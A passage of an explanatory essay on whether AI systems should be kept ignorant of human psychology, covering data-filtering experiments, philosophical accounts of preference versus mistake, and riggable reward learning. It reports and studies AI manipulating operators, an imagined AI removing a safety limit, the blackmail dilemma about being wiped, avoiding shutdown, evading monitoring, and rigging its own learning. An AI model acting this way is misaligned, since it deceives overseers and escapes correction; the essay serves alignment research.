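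They also argue that a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. An AI that can predict how its operators will react to each possible report needs to be changed only a little to pick the report that gets the reaction that best serves its goal. Experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues offer some support. The researchers trained one system to predict players' choices, and were then able to steer players just by training a second system against it.

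Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that someone might extort an AI by threatening what it cares about, that detailed simulations of people might be able to suffer, and that a model of goal-directed people might contain parts with goals of their own.

### The behaviourist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described an AI that would leave people out of its models. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, defines it as a genie that models minds only in ways its designers have approved. In Bostrom's terminology, a genie is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviourist genie that designs bridges, for example, might treat pedestrians as 80-kilogram loads that tend to arrive in groups, without representing why anyone wants to cross. It could still be extremely good with materials and machines, which might be enough to achieve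 something important.

To build such a genie, the designers would need a set of approved models that are too crude to be dangerous. They would also need a reliable way to notice when the genie tried to model a person or anything people had affected, which includes nearly everything in a city. The genie might have to know somewhat more about its programmers to understand their instructions, but not enough to manipulate them. Arbital discusses having people check each new subject before the genie may think about it, and mentions a genie that proposes one a second. At a minute per check, the 86,400 checks a day would require 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

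In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives that name to a limit that makes an AI leave some part of reality out of its model of the world, or represent it only crudely. Ideally the limit would be reflectively stable, meaning that an AI able to rewrite itself would not want to remove it. He wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to do this.

Keeping an AI from modelling people is difficult because facts are connected. Suppose we want to build an excellent mathematician that never learns whether 333 is prime. It must not add up the digits, because their sum, 9, shows that 333 is divisible by 3. It also must not multiply 3 by 111. We would have to damage its arithmetic in many places to hide one fact.

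An AI may also replace a forbidden model with something that does the same job. Suppose an AI that manages an electricity grid is forbidden to model people. Demand jumps when a popular television programme ends, because viewers get up and put the kettle on. The AI needs to predict the jump, so it learns a quantity that rises at the end of popular programmes, rises more in cold weather and falls during holidays. It has then learned a good deal about what viewers do, even though none of its variables is labelled "viewers".

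Yudkowsky points out that most practical exclusions need not be perfect. We might not mind if the grid's AI knew about kettles, as long as it couldn't work out how to deceive its operators. But a capable AI might notice the limit and remove it. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a forum post, describes an imaginary AI whose makers have stopped it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI discovers a strange gap in its thinking. The gap looks like a safety measure, but a hostile intruder might have put it there, so the AI removes it to check. This is one invented story, and it concerns aliens instead of people. Still, an AI that serves people has good reason to check who is giving it orders, which would give it at least as strong a reason to investigate a gap in its knowledge of people.

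### What ignorance costs

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, has objected to avoiding human models on the grounds that an AI that knows nothing about people doesn't know what they want it to do. Any information that helps an AI find the goal its users have in mind is information about its users. Suppose people want an AI to do exactly one of 1,024 equally likely things. Identifying the right one takes ten bits of information (log₂ 1,024), and all ten bits are information about people. If the developers withhold five of them, 32 possibilities remain.

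Shah therefore treats modelling people as a matter of degree, which he thinks depends mainly on the AI's task. An AI that sells things needs a detailed model of customers, but DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needs to know almost nothing about people. Shah would like developers to direct AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

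Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge most of these difficulties. Designing a transport system requires knowing something about its passengers. Even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who set them. Even if developers had a superhuman theorem-prover that knew nothing about people, it wouldn't be obvious how to use it to make the future better. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many tasks well. An anonymous commenter on Arbital's entry doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety.

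The commenter has been right so far. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to develop a model of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers of the most capable general systems have since chosen to train them on human text.

The same comment also objects that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it started to think about people, something else would already be badly wrong with it. Shah takes a similar view of very powerful systems. He thinks an AI confined to science might be less risky than others while it is only somewhat more intelligent than people, but that a vastly more intelligent one with goals of its own might want more resources, learn about people quickly and turn on them. Nobody would have taught it to care about what people want. Keeping an AI ignorant delays both its power over people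 and its alignment, so it helps only if developers use the time for something else.

### Overseers teach the AI about themselves

In a conversation with Shah in 2021, Garrabrant gave a reason for avoiding human models that the earlier essay had left out. Developers who inspect an AI's internal workings may one day be able to tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but Garrabrant had almost no hope that they could tell whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. If the AI isn't supposed to think about people at all, developers have the easier task of checking whether it does.

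But inspectors who give the AI feedback also teach it about themselves. They can judge only its results, such as whether its bridge stays up in a simulation, or they can also judge the steps of its reasoning, which discourages strange or dangerous ways of getting a good result. However, each step they praise or reject shows the AI something about how they think. Shah said he had not appreciated this before the conversation. He guessed, with figures he was openly making up, that such feedback might multiply a physics AI's information about people by ten, but add only about 1 per cent to a marketing AI's. If that is roughly right, feedback on reasoning proportionally adds the most knowledge of people to the systems that would otherwise be easiest to keep ignorant of them.

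Developers could avoid this by judging only results. The AI would then have to discover by trial and error how to reason, somewhat as evolution did, and its methods might be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant wasn't sure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah thought a plan based on human oversight was far more likely to succeed, because he expected overseers to be good enough at catching manipulation.

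They disagree mainly about how well inspection will work. If overseers can recognise manipulation, it matters little that they also teach the AI about people, but if they can't, they may be training it to manipulate them undetected.

### Can developers keep the facts hidden?

In 2021, Paul Christiano examined keeping an AI ignorant about people for a narrower purpose. An AI trained to answer questions might learn to give the answer a person would give instead of an honest one. If the AI knew too little about people to predict their answers, honesty might be easier to learn.

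Christiano decided against relying on keeping an AI from modelling people, partly because it can learn about them indirectly. Anything people have made contains information about them, from the height of a door handle to the headings in a filing system. An AI can also learn which concepts people use from its training questions and answers, which no developer can leave out.

Small leaks of information about people add up. Suppose an AI is predicting whether its overseers tend to skim long documents, and each text it reads contains a hint that is right 51 per cent of the time. One hint is almost worthless, but if the hints are independent and the AI goes with the majority of 10,000 of them, it will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Those 10,000 texts would be a tiny fraction of a modern training set, which contains hundreds of millions of documents.

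Christiano's broader concern was that safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that was getting better at working things out. Security engineers call this "security through obscurity" and distrust it. They prefer to assume that an attacker knows how a lock works, and to keep only the key secret. They can replace a stolen key, but developers can't change human nature once an AI has worked it out. Christiano preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood both people and its own training, though he would reconsider hiding information if everything else failed.

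It would also be hard to tell whether the AI was still ignorant about people. To test whether an AI knows a password, developers could give several copies different passwords and see whether an examiner could read the right one from each copy's internal activity. But they can't train copies in worlds with different kinds of people, so an examiner who already knows what people are like may find it hard to separate what the AI knows from what the examiner has read into its activity.

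### Leaving a technical subject out of the training text

Since that debate, researchers have tested how well withholding works for dangerous technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained two or more words from a list of technical terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

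The filtered models were about as good as the others at unrelated tasks, but they did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the missing subject. The effect of filtering also withstood 10,000 further steps of training, on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, far better than safeguards added after a model had learned the subject. Those safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

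But a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the summary of a relevant research paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text, could prevent this. No defence worked when the researchers both trained the model further and put the summary in the prompt.

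Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at Anthropic. When they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, the model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter cut the model's margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. No other ability declined significantly at this setting.

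Even for weapons, it was hard to specify what to remove. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial examples. When they added the best classifier to their filter as a second check on real text, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing single tokens instead of whole documents, which might spare the harmless parts of a partly harmful page.

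### Leaving out text about AI

Training text also contains a lot about AI, including how developers train and monitor it and how it might deceive them. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could remove research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to misbehave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a much broader filter, which removed most discussion of AI and unflattering portrayals of other non-human intelligent beings. It caught about 9 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

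The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding a shutdown. They also trained models on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents in which AIs behaved well or badly. These documents covered only some of the scenarios.

| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
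|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding examples of well-behaved AIs helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues think this is because many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AIs in such situations, so it had learned little about what was wrong with the harmful action. The advantage of adding examples remained after the models were trained further as assistants. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the examples chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, against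 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

These were small models answering questions with two options, and a more capable model might act differently when doing real work. But the result agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that Claude learned more from good reasons than from good choices alone. It also gives reason to doubt that ignorance of manipulation would make an AI honest. A model that had never read about fraudsters might be worse at defrauding people, but it might also fail to recognise that a reply it was about to send was fraudulent. This is only an analogy, because the researchers did not filter text about people.

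Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out precise facts that would help an AI avoid detection. For example, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model work out when they are watching. This supports the case for withholding such facts.

### What a model can infer from a conversation

Developers can easily avoid giving an AI a profile of its user, but the AI may infer one from what the user writes. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes work by Staab and colleagues in which language models accurately inferred the age, gender, education and social status of a text's author, even after an attempt to anonymise it. For example, someone who asks how to get a refund on a student railcard before term starts has revealed a likely age range and occupation without mentioning either.

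Models also represent these traits internally. In another project that Nguyen describes, researchers trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to identify characteristics of the person writing. The probes were almost perfect on the data used to develop them, and 80 per cent accurate on average in real conversations. Their accuracy improved as a conversation went on.

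Filtering the training text can't remove information that the user types into the prompt, just as it couldn't stop the biology models from using a research summary. If an AI talks to someone every day, withholding a profile of them mostly delays what the AI will learn anyway, though it can protect facts the person never mentions or hints at.

### Has anyone tried to remove knowledge of psychology?

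Nobody appears to have published an attempt to remove knowledge of human psychology from a language model. Nguyen lists unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge after training, as a promising way to reduce the risks of models' social reasoning, but reports no trial of it.

The closest experiment, in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), had a different purpose, which was to find which parameters a model relies on for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In one of the tests, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and does not look inside. A model with theory of mind should distinguish what the bag contains (popcorn) from what Sam expects (chocolate).

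Wu and colleagues identified the parameters that most affected answers to such questions, excluded any that were important for language in general, and replaced the rest with average values. Changing as little as 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced its scores on these questions. The models still predicted ordinary text nearly as well, but they repeated passages less accurately, and most did worse on a broad test of knowledge.

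The parameters the researchers changed help these models keep track of the positions of words, and apparently don't store facts about people. A model that loses track of who looked in the bag can't work out what Sam believes. In models that handle word order by another method, the researchers found no small set of parameters with the same effect, and one such model even improved after the change. The experiment therefore damaged social reasoning by damaging something more basic, so it is little evidence that anyone could remove social reasoning on its own.

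A model's statements about minds are also a poor measure of how well it understands them. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to things, including themselves. When the researchers disabled the effects of this training, a model's rating of its own mind rose from 2.17 to 4.77, but its scores on two tests of theory of mind hardly changed. Training a model to deny that it understands people could similarly leave its understanding intact.

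### Why people are harder to leave out than viruses

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that a model can learn from only a small share of its training text. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Being offensive takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text.

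Developers could probably filter out many of the papers that report precise psychological facts, such as how much a random number raises people's bids for chocolate. But the model would still read thousands of accounts by people who bought something in a queue and regretted it, and it could work out the pattern without seeing the word "anchoring" or "impulse". Documents about viruses are fairly easy to find because they contain technical terms, whereas the vocabulary of human motives includes words like "want", "afraid" and "sorry", which also appear in novels, recipes and customer complaints. Even if a filter removed 80 per cent of documents, the rest would still consist of things that people had chosen to write for other people, and developers would have to repeat it five times to train on the same amount of text.

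A language model also needs some of this knowledge to understand what people say to it. Someone who asks "Is there any way to make this shorter?" usually wants a shorter version, not the answer "yes". *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls theory of mind "dual-use", because an AI needs it to manipulate and deceive people, although it might also help with alignment. Much of biology is dual-use as well, but a model can help with homework without knowing how to make a virus more infectious, while it probably couldn't help anyone without understanding their requests.

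Even if developers produced a model that was ignorant of people, someone could easily teach it about them. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of further training is not a large amount, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They expect the main obstacle to such retraining to be a shortage of good text about biological weapons. Text about people is plentiful, and every chatbot user supplies more.

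AI systems for narrow scientific problems are a more promising case. A system trained on protein structures learns little about people, so its developers don't have to remove that knowledge. This may be the most practical form of Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal, although such systems can't do most of what people now use language models for.

Developers of language models can still try to hide facts about their checks and updates from the models. These facts are precise and appear in few documents, most of which the developers control. But keeping them out of the training text isn't enough if the AI can read them later. In the blackmail dilemma, for example, the AI had to read emails to do its job, and it learned from them about the plan to wipe it. Developers therefore also have to limit what the AI can read at work, which gets harder as they give it more of the company's work.

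## Philosophical ways to tell a preference from a mistake

Developers who can't keep a language model from learning how people behave still have to decide which behaviour it should treat as a mistake. Philosophers have proposed rules for this for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and one case shows how the rules differ. Karl smokes fifteen cigarettes a day and says he wants to quit. Twice he has thrown away a full packet, and both times he bought another within a week. Perhaps he wants to quit and is addicted, or perhaps he wants to smoke and tells people what they hope to hear. His words are behaviour too, so by Armstrong and Mindermann's proof nothing he says or does can settle this without a normative assumption. That assumption might come from common sense, better information, Karl's own thoughts or the social role of the AI. These sources require an AI to know very different amounts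 about Karl, and most of what it learns could also help it sell him cigarettes.

### Interpreting Karl from scratch

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks how the physical facts about a person, whom he calls Karl, determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about Karl, including how he would move in situations that never arise, but starts with no facts about his mind. The interpreter infers Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from the physical facts by applying principles that Lewis takes from common sense.

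Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want. The interpreter has to judge this by their own standards, but should allow for Karl's different evidence and upbringing. The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, no other option open to him should have higher expected utility than the one he takes.

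Lewis's other four principles connect Karl's mind with his language. Karl mostly tries to speak the truth and expects the same of others (truthfulness). His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason to deceive (manifestation). The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules (generativity). His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours (the triangle principle). Lewis thought there should also be a manifestation principle for desires, but he could not quite see how to state it. With that principle, we could judge how far to trust "I want to quit".

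Charity and rationalization together exclude the absurd explanations that Occam's razor leaves open:

| Account of Karl | Rationalization | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| He wants nothing and smokes anyway | Satisfied, because all his options tie | Violated |
| He wants to do exactly what he does, whatever that is | Satisfied | Violated |
| He wants to avoid everything he does | Violated | Violated |
| He wants to ruin his health, and smoking is a rare success | Mostly violated | Violated |
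| He wants to smoke | Satisfied | Depends on the interpreter |
| He wants to quit but is addicted | Violated whenever he lights up | Satisfied |

Rationalization can't do this alone, because for someone who wants nothing, no option is better than smoking. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, explains that Lewis later expanded charity to include "principles of humanity", which limit what anyone can intelligibly want. These rule out a basic craving for a saucer of mud, and also an arbitrary list of desires, such as to smoke at 8.14, drop a spoon at 8.15 and miss Thursday's bus, even if the list exactly matches what Karl did that week.

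Donald Davidson, who named radical interpretation in 1973, also relied on charity. Lewis quotes Davidson's aim of finding the person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the main difference is that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, whereas Lewis's may also use the mechanisms inside Karl's head. The impossibility result doesn't rule out either project, because both add an assumption of charity to the data.

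The principles conflict over the last two accounts in the table, which are the ones we wanted to decide between. Lewis expected such cases. He mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief, for whom no interpretation satisfies every principle and different compromises give different answers. He accepted that the truth may be indeterminate there, but not that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that some principle was still missing.

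On Elliott's reading, Karl's words are more likely to be true. By common sense, we expect people to be only roughly rational, and we identify a desire by what that state usually does in people, not in one person. Karl can therefore have a real desire to quit that hardly ever stops him, provided that the same kind of brain state usually leads people to give things up. An interpreter thus has to understand people in general before it can understand Karl. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that his original statement of the problem focused too much on the individual.

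Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, doubt that the method works. What counts as charitable depends on the interpreter, so a contented smoker, a former smoker and a lung surgeon could all interpret Karl charitably and disagree. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also argue that it may be impossible to separate a person's beliefs from their desires by looking at their choices. In the decision theory that Davidson and Lewis relied on, choices fix only the product of probability and utility. For example, two smokers might each get 60 units of pleasure from smoking. One thinks the chance of serious illness is 10 per cent and would count it as a loss of 500. The other puts the chance at 50 per cent and the loss at 100. Both expect to lose 50, which is less than the pleasure they gain, so both smoke. If the true chance is 50 per cent, only the first is making a mistake,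 because that smoker should expect to lose 250.

Accurate health warnings would separate these two, since the first would stop smoking and the second would continue. Elliott's version of Lewis's theory takes into account how a person would behave after receiving new evidence. But Karl accepts the warnings, says he wants to quit and lights another cigarette, so new evidence can distinguish ignorance from preference without distinguishing either from addiction.

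*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* turns this kind of interpretation into a program for an imaginary computer with unlimited power. The program searches for a decision procedure that matches the causal structure of Karl's brain, compresses his behaviour well and makes him look as reasonable as possible. It then works out his values by considering how they might develop, giving more weight to developments that meet Karl's own standards for making decisions. The program therefore combines a preference for short explanations, which is insufficient by itself, with charity towards Karl. But it needs a complete causal model of Karl's brain and the world before it can start, and Lewis's interpreter needs much the same. Either could predict everything Karl would do before working out what he values, so this method requires an AI to be powerful before it is aligned.

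### What Karl would want if he knew more

Philosophers in another tradition ask what Karl would want under better conditions. Many economists and philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies their preferences. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes three versions of this view. Actual preferences are the ones people have when they choose, which for Karl at the pub means a cigarette. Informed preferences are those people can form with accurate information and careful judgement. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

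A common objection to ideal preferences is that idealising Karl turns him into someone else. Fumagalli cites the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that a self with a radically different brain is "a different individual altogether", and Connie Rosati's point that the actual person might not recognise the ideal one's judgements as authoritative. A Karl who had mastered all of medicine and felt no craving might have more in common with Karl's doctor than with Karl. Some philosophers therefore ask what the ideal Karl would want for the actual one. He might recommend nicotine patches, which he wouldn't need himself. This is an improvement, but it still relies on the advice of someone who is effectively a different person.

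Critics also fear that such theories justify paternalism. An AI that claimed to know Karl's informed preferences could cancel his tobacco order and tell him that this was what he really wanted. A theory of what is good for Karl doesn't by itself justify imposing it on him, and he may well have an informed preference for making his own decisions. But an AI that simply maximised the satisfaction of his informed preferences would need no further permission to intervene, so Karl's freedom would depend on how much weight it gave to his wish to be left alone.

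Fumagalli rejects ideal preferences as untenable and defends informed ones, which have to meet two modest conditions. People should have accurate information about their options, and their preferences should be consistent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance, can lose money by repeatedly paying to swap one option for another. Experiments suggest that people correct such inconsistencies when they notice them. Some economists object that people have no inner rational self whose preferences we could discover. Fumagalli replies that the theory doesn't require one, because the conditions apply to preferences however they came about.

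One of his examples is a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It counts one option as clearly better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice varies with circumstances that shouldn't matter, the method doesn't rank the options unless the person has made a demonstrable mistake. A mistake here means choosing based on a belief that contradicts the available information, when the person would otherwise have chosen differently. Karl makes such a mistake if he buys a brand because he thinks it is harmless, although the packet in his hand is labelled harmful, but not if he has read the label and buys it anyway.

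The method can still narrow the range of possible values. Karl might pay up to £8 for a packet at breakfast and up to £20 outside the pub. His packet is worth something between those figures, so £25 is too much, but the method can't determine whether he should pay the shop's price of £16. If we include the hour after a visit to his doctor, when he wouldn't take a packet for nothing, the range starts at zero. Fumagalli thinks critics greatly exaggerate how often people's preferences are this ambiguous, and he may be right about most purchases, but Karl's case is ambiguous. Requiring consistency doesn't help much either, because Karl could become consistent by never smoking again or by giving up the idea of quitting.

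Working out Karl's informed preferences takes relatively little psychology. An AI needs records of what he chose in different circumstances and some evidence of what he knew at the time, but no theory of how his brain produces a choice. But the records also show that he gives in outside the pub and not at the doctor's, which would be useful to a tobacco company. Working out his ideal preferences takes much more psychology, because the AI would have to predict how he would respond to facts he will never learn.

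### Building a utility function from Karl's thoughts

In 2019, Armstrong proposed looking for preferences in people's mental models. His research agenda aims to construct a utility function that sums up what one person wants at one time. It builds this function from partial preferences, in which someone compares two imagined situations that differ in a single respect. For example, Karl may think how good a cigarette would be with his coffee, and a minute later how much he would like to climb the stairs without coughing. Armstrong chooses to count such thoughts as preferences and acknowledges that this is a normative assumption. The approach avoids the impossibility result because Karl's thoughts are part of how his mind works rather than part of his behavior.

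At any moment Karl has only a few of these thoughts, so the AI has to find out what he would think if someone asked. Armstrong allows only short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation can create new preferences. "Would you miss it after a year?" is acceptable, but a half-hour film about diseased lungs is not.

The AI then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to situations that Karl has never considered and adds them up, weighted by their strength. Karl's preferences about his own preferences can change the weights. Say his craving has a weight of 6 and his wish for healthy lungs a weight of 4. If he strongly wishes that he didn't have the craving, and this halves its weight, health outweighs the craving by 4 to 3. If he wishes this only weakly, and the craving loses just a fifth of its weight, it still outweighs health by 4.8 to 4. Armstrong wanted this flexibility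 because a vague wish to be a different sort of person shouldn't always override something the person cares about deeply.

The method also corrects some false beliefs. If Karl smokes only because he wrongly thinks it calms him, the AI should record a preference for being calm and look for something that works. But the method isn't meant to make Karl a better person. A selfish person's utility function will be selfish, unless that person wishes to be less selfish.

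Armstrong foresaw that people might reject the result. If an AI told Karl what he really wanted, Karl would very likely say no just because a machine had said it. Armstrong suggested involving people in constructing the function, and added that if it seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to manipulate them subtly towards accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. Subtle manipulation is also hard to reconcile with Gorman and Armstrong's later warning. An AI that had completed this process would know what Karl thinks about, how strongly each thought moves him and which questions would change his mind, and it would have a reason to use that knowledge on him.

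Charlie Steiner, another researcher in AI alignment, liked the agenda better than most but thought it contained too many hand-designed parts. In fields such as image recognition, large models with a lot of computing power eventually beat systems that researchers built from steps they could understand. He also distrusted preferences about preferences, since people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if anyone carried them out. Karl might say that willpower should always come before comfort without meaning that an AI should withhold his painkillers.

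Steiner's deeper worry was that an AI trained only to predict Karl may do best by tracking the nicotine in his blood, and nothing at that level corresponds to wanting to quit. One reader answered that people learn one another's values despite having very different brains. Steiner replied that the level of description matters in unfamiliar situations. Someone who wants to be healthy might happily accept artificial lungs, but an AI that had recorded this as a preference for a particular state of the lungs would refuse them.

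Steiner later described an alternative in *New year, new research agenda post*. The AI builds a huge number of predictive models of a person, each of which includes a claim about what the person values. It ranks them using starting rules and labelled examples, looks in the best models for how the person wants others to model them, adjusts the rules accordingly and repeats. In Steiner's example, a model in which a smoker wants cigarettes predicts him well, but he wants others to see the cigarettes as an addiction, so the AI would adjust its rules towards his view of himself.

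This seems closer than the other proposals to what people mean when they say they want to quit. But the AI has to recognise the smoker's wish in the first round, before it has adjusted anything. If the starting rules reward only accurate prediction, the best model might treat "I'm addicted" as one more thing smokers say. Steiner says he can't yet solve the problem of which judgements about biases to build in at the start. He also thinks nobody could design a satisfactory value learner, even with unlimited computing power. His AI would also be an expert at predicting people before it knew which of its models to trust.

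### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think an AI should decide what Karl really wants. They reject the assumptions that his values amount to a set of preferences, that rationality means satisfying those preferences as far as possible, and that an AI should satisfy them for him. Karl may have no exchange rate between extra years of life and evenings outside the pub with his oldest friends. If so, an AI that gives each a number and adds them up is inventing one. They suggest representing such values with several separate scores, or with ranges, so that some options remain unranked.

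Armstrong knew that people don't have utility functions. He wanted to construct one anyway because he expected it to stay stable when an AI modifies itself, whereas a looser set of preferences might drift. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that developers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent only within a limited task. Which of them is right probably depends on the AI, because drift matters much more in a system that rewrites itself than in one with a limited task, such as answering questions about cigarettes.

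Karl's preferences also change over time and between settings, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences can't be the target for a general assistant. They would use learned reward functions only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. For everything else, they think an AI should follow norms suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. Such norms can guide an assistant without settling whether Karl's craving is a preference or a mistake. A clinic's assistant could press him about a missed appointment, because he signed up for help with quitting. A shop's assistant could sell him a packet but not send him offers at the time of day when he usually weakens. A general assistant might answer his questions honestly and leave the decision to him.

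The normative assumptions are now about what an AI in a certain position may do. People may agree on these more easily, but they will not always agree. Tobacco companies would want a say in the norms for shops, and a majority could adopt norms for the clinic that Karl finds insulting. The charge of paternalism then applies to the people who write the norms as much as to the AI.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026), a later project with a similar name, looks for principles in the reasons people give for preferring one answer to another. A language model condenses several people's reasons into one general principle, with instructions to leave out the details of each context. The principle then applies widely, but someone has to add the context back when applying it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that even a perfectly clear principle may not determine what to do in a particular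 case. For example, Karl tells his assistant that he has quit smoking, and three weeks later he asks it at midnight where he can buy cigarettes. "Respect the user's decisions" could mean respecting his decision to quit or his decision to buy cigarettes. The assistant still has to interpret what Karl wants, but it can do that by asking one question, such as whether he still wants help staying off cigarettes.

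Role-based norms require the least knowledge of any one person of all these approaches. A shop's assistant can obey the rule about offers without ever learning when Karl weakens, and it would be safer not to know. A conversational assistant needs to know more, because it has to recognise what would count as manipulating Karl in order to avoid it. It still doesn't need a complete account of his desires, which is another reason to doubt that alignment always requires knowing what people want. An AI in a limited role could behave well before it knows the people it serves in detail. But an AI that works alone for weeks on problems that the people who agreed on its norms didn't foresee would need some idea of what those people want to extend the norms sensibly.

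## Computational methods for safer preference learning

An AI that keeps learning what people want while it works for them can influence what it learns. It might ask whoever will give the most convenient answer, or avoid asking at all. Computer scientists have designed goals that would give an AI less reason to do this, even if it understood people well enough to succeed. Their proofs assume that developers can make an AI pursue the goal they write down, so they apply to an AI that its developers are still teaching, but not to one that already has other goals.

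### Learning that the AI cannot steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The first parent the child asks decides which. Success comes more easily to bankers, so the child expects to score 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's. A child who wants a high score, and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because choosing whom to ask already decided the career.

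The child may even lose points by both the banker's standard and the doctor's in order to choose between them. If asking the mother takes away one point whatever the career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have scored one point higher by either standard (10 instead of 9 by the banker's, 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's).

To define the problem in general, let h be a complete history of what the AI does and observes, and let μ be an environment, meaning a full account of how the world would respond to anything the AI did. A learning process gives each reward function a probability, P(R | h), after each history. The process is unriggable if the average reward function that the AI expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is riggable. The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the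 reward function and the history is only evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summing over all environments μ

The AI's actions can change which evidence it sees, but they do not appear in P(R | μ). Whether the child's learning meets these conditions depends on the child's beliefs about the parents.

| What the child believes | Type of learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
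| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even whichever parent the child asks, but the answers may differ |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can switch its goal to making its opponent win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half whether or not it switches, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI switches its goal.

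Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career choice on a small grid. Each AI started one step from money, worth 10 to a banker, and one step from a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father was nearer than the mother, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. One AI took its career from the first parent it asked, and until then gave each career a 50 per cent chance. The other had an uninfluenceable goal, to follow whatever the mother would say.

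| Parents' answers | What the first AI did | Score it expected | Its correct score | Score of the uninfluenceable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walked to the mother and back, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

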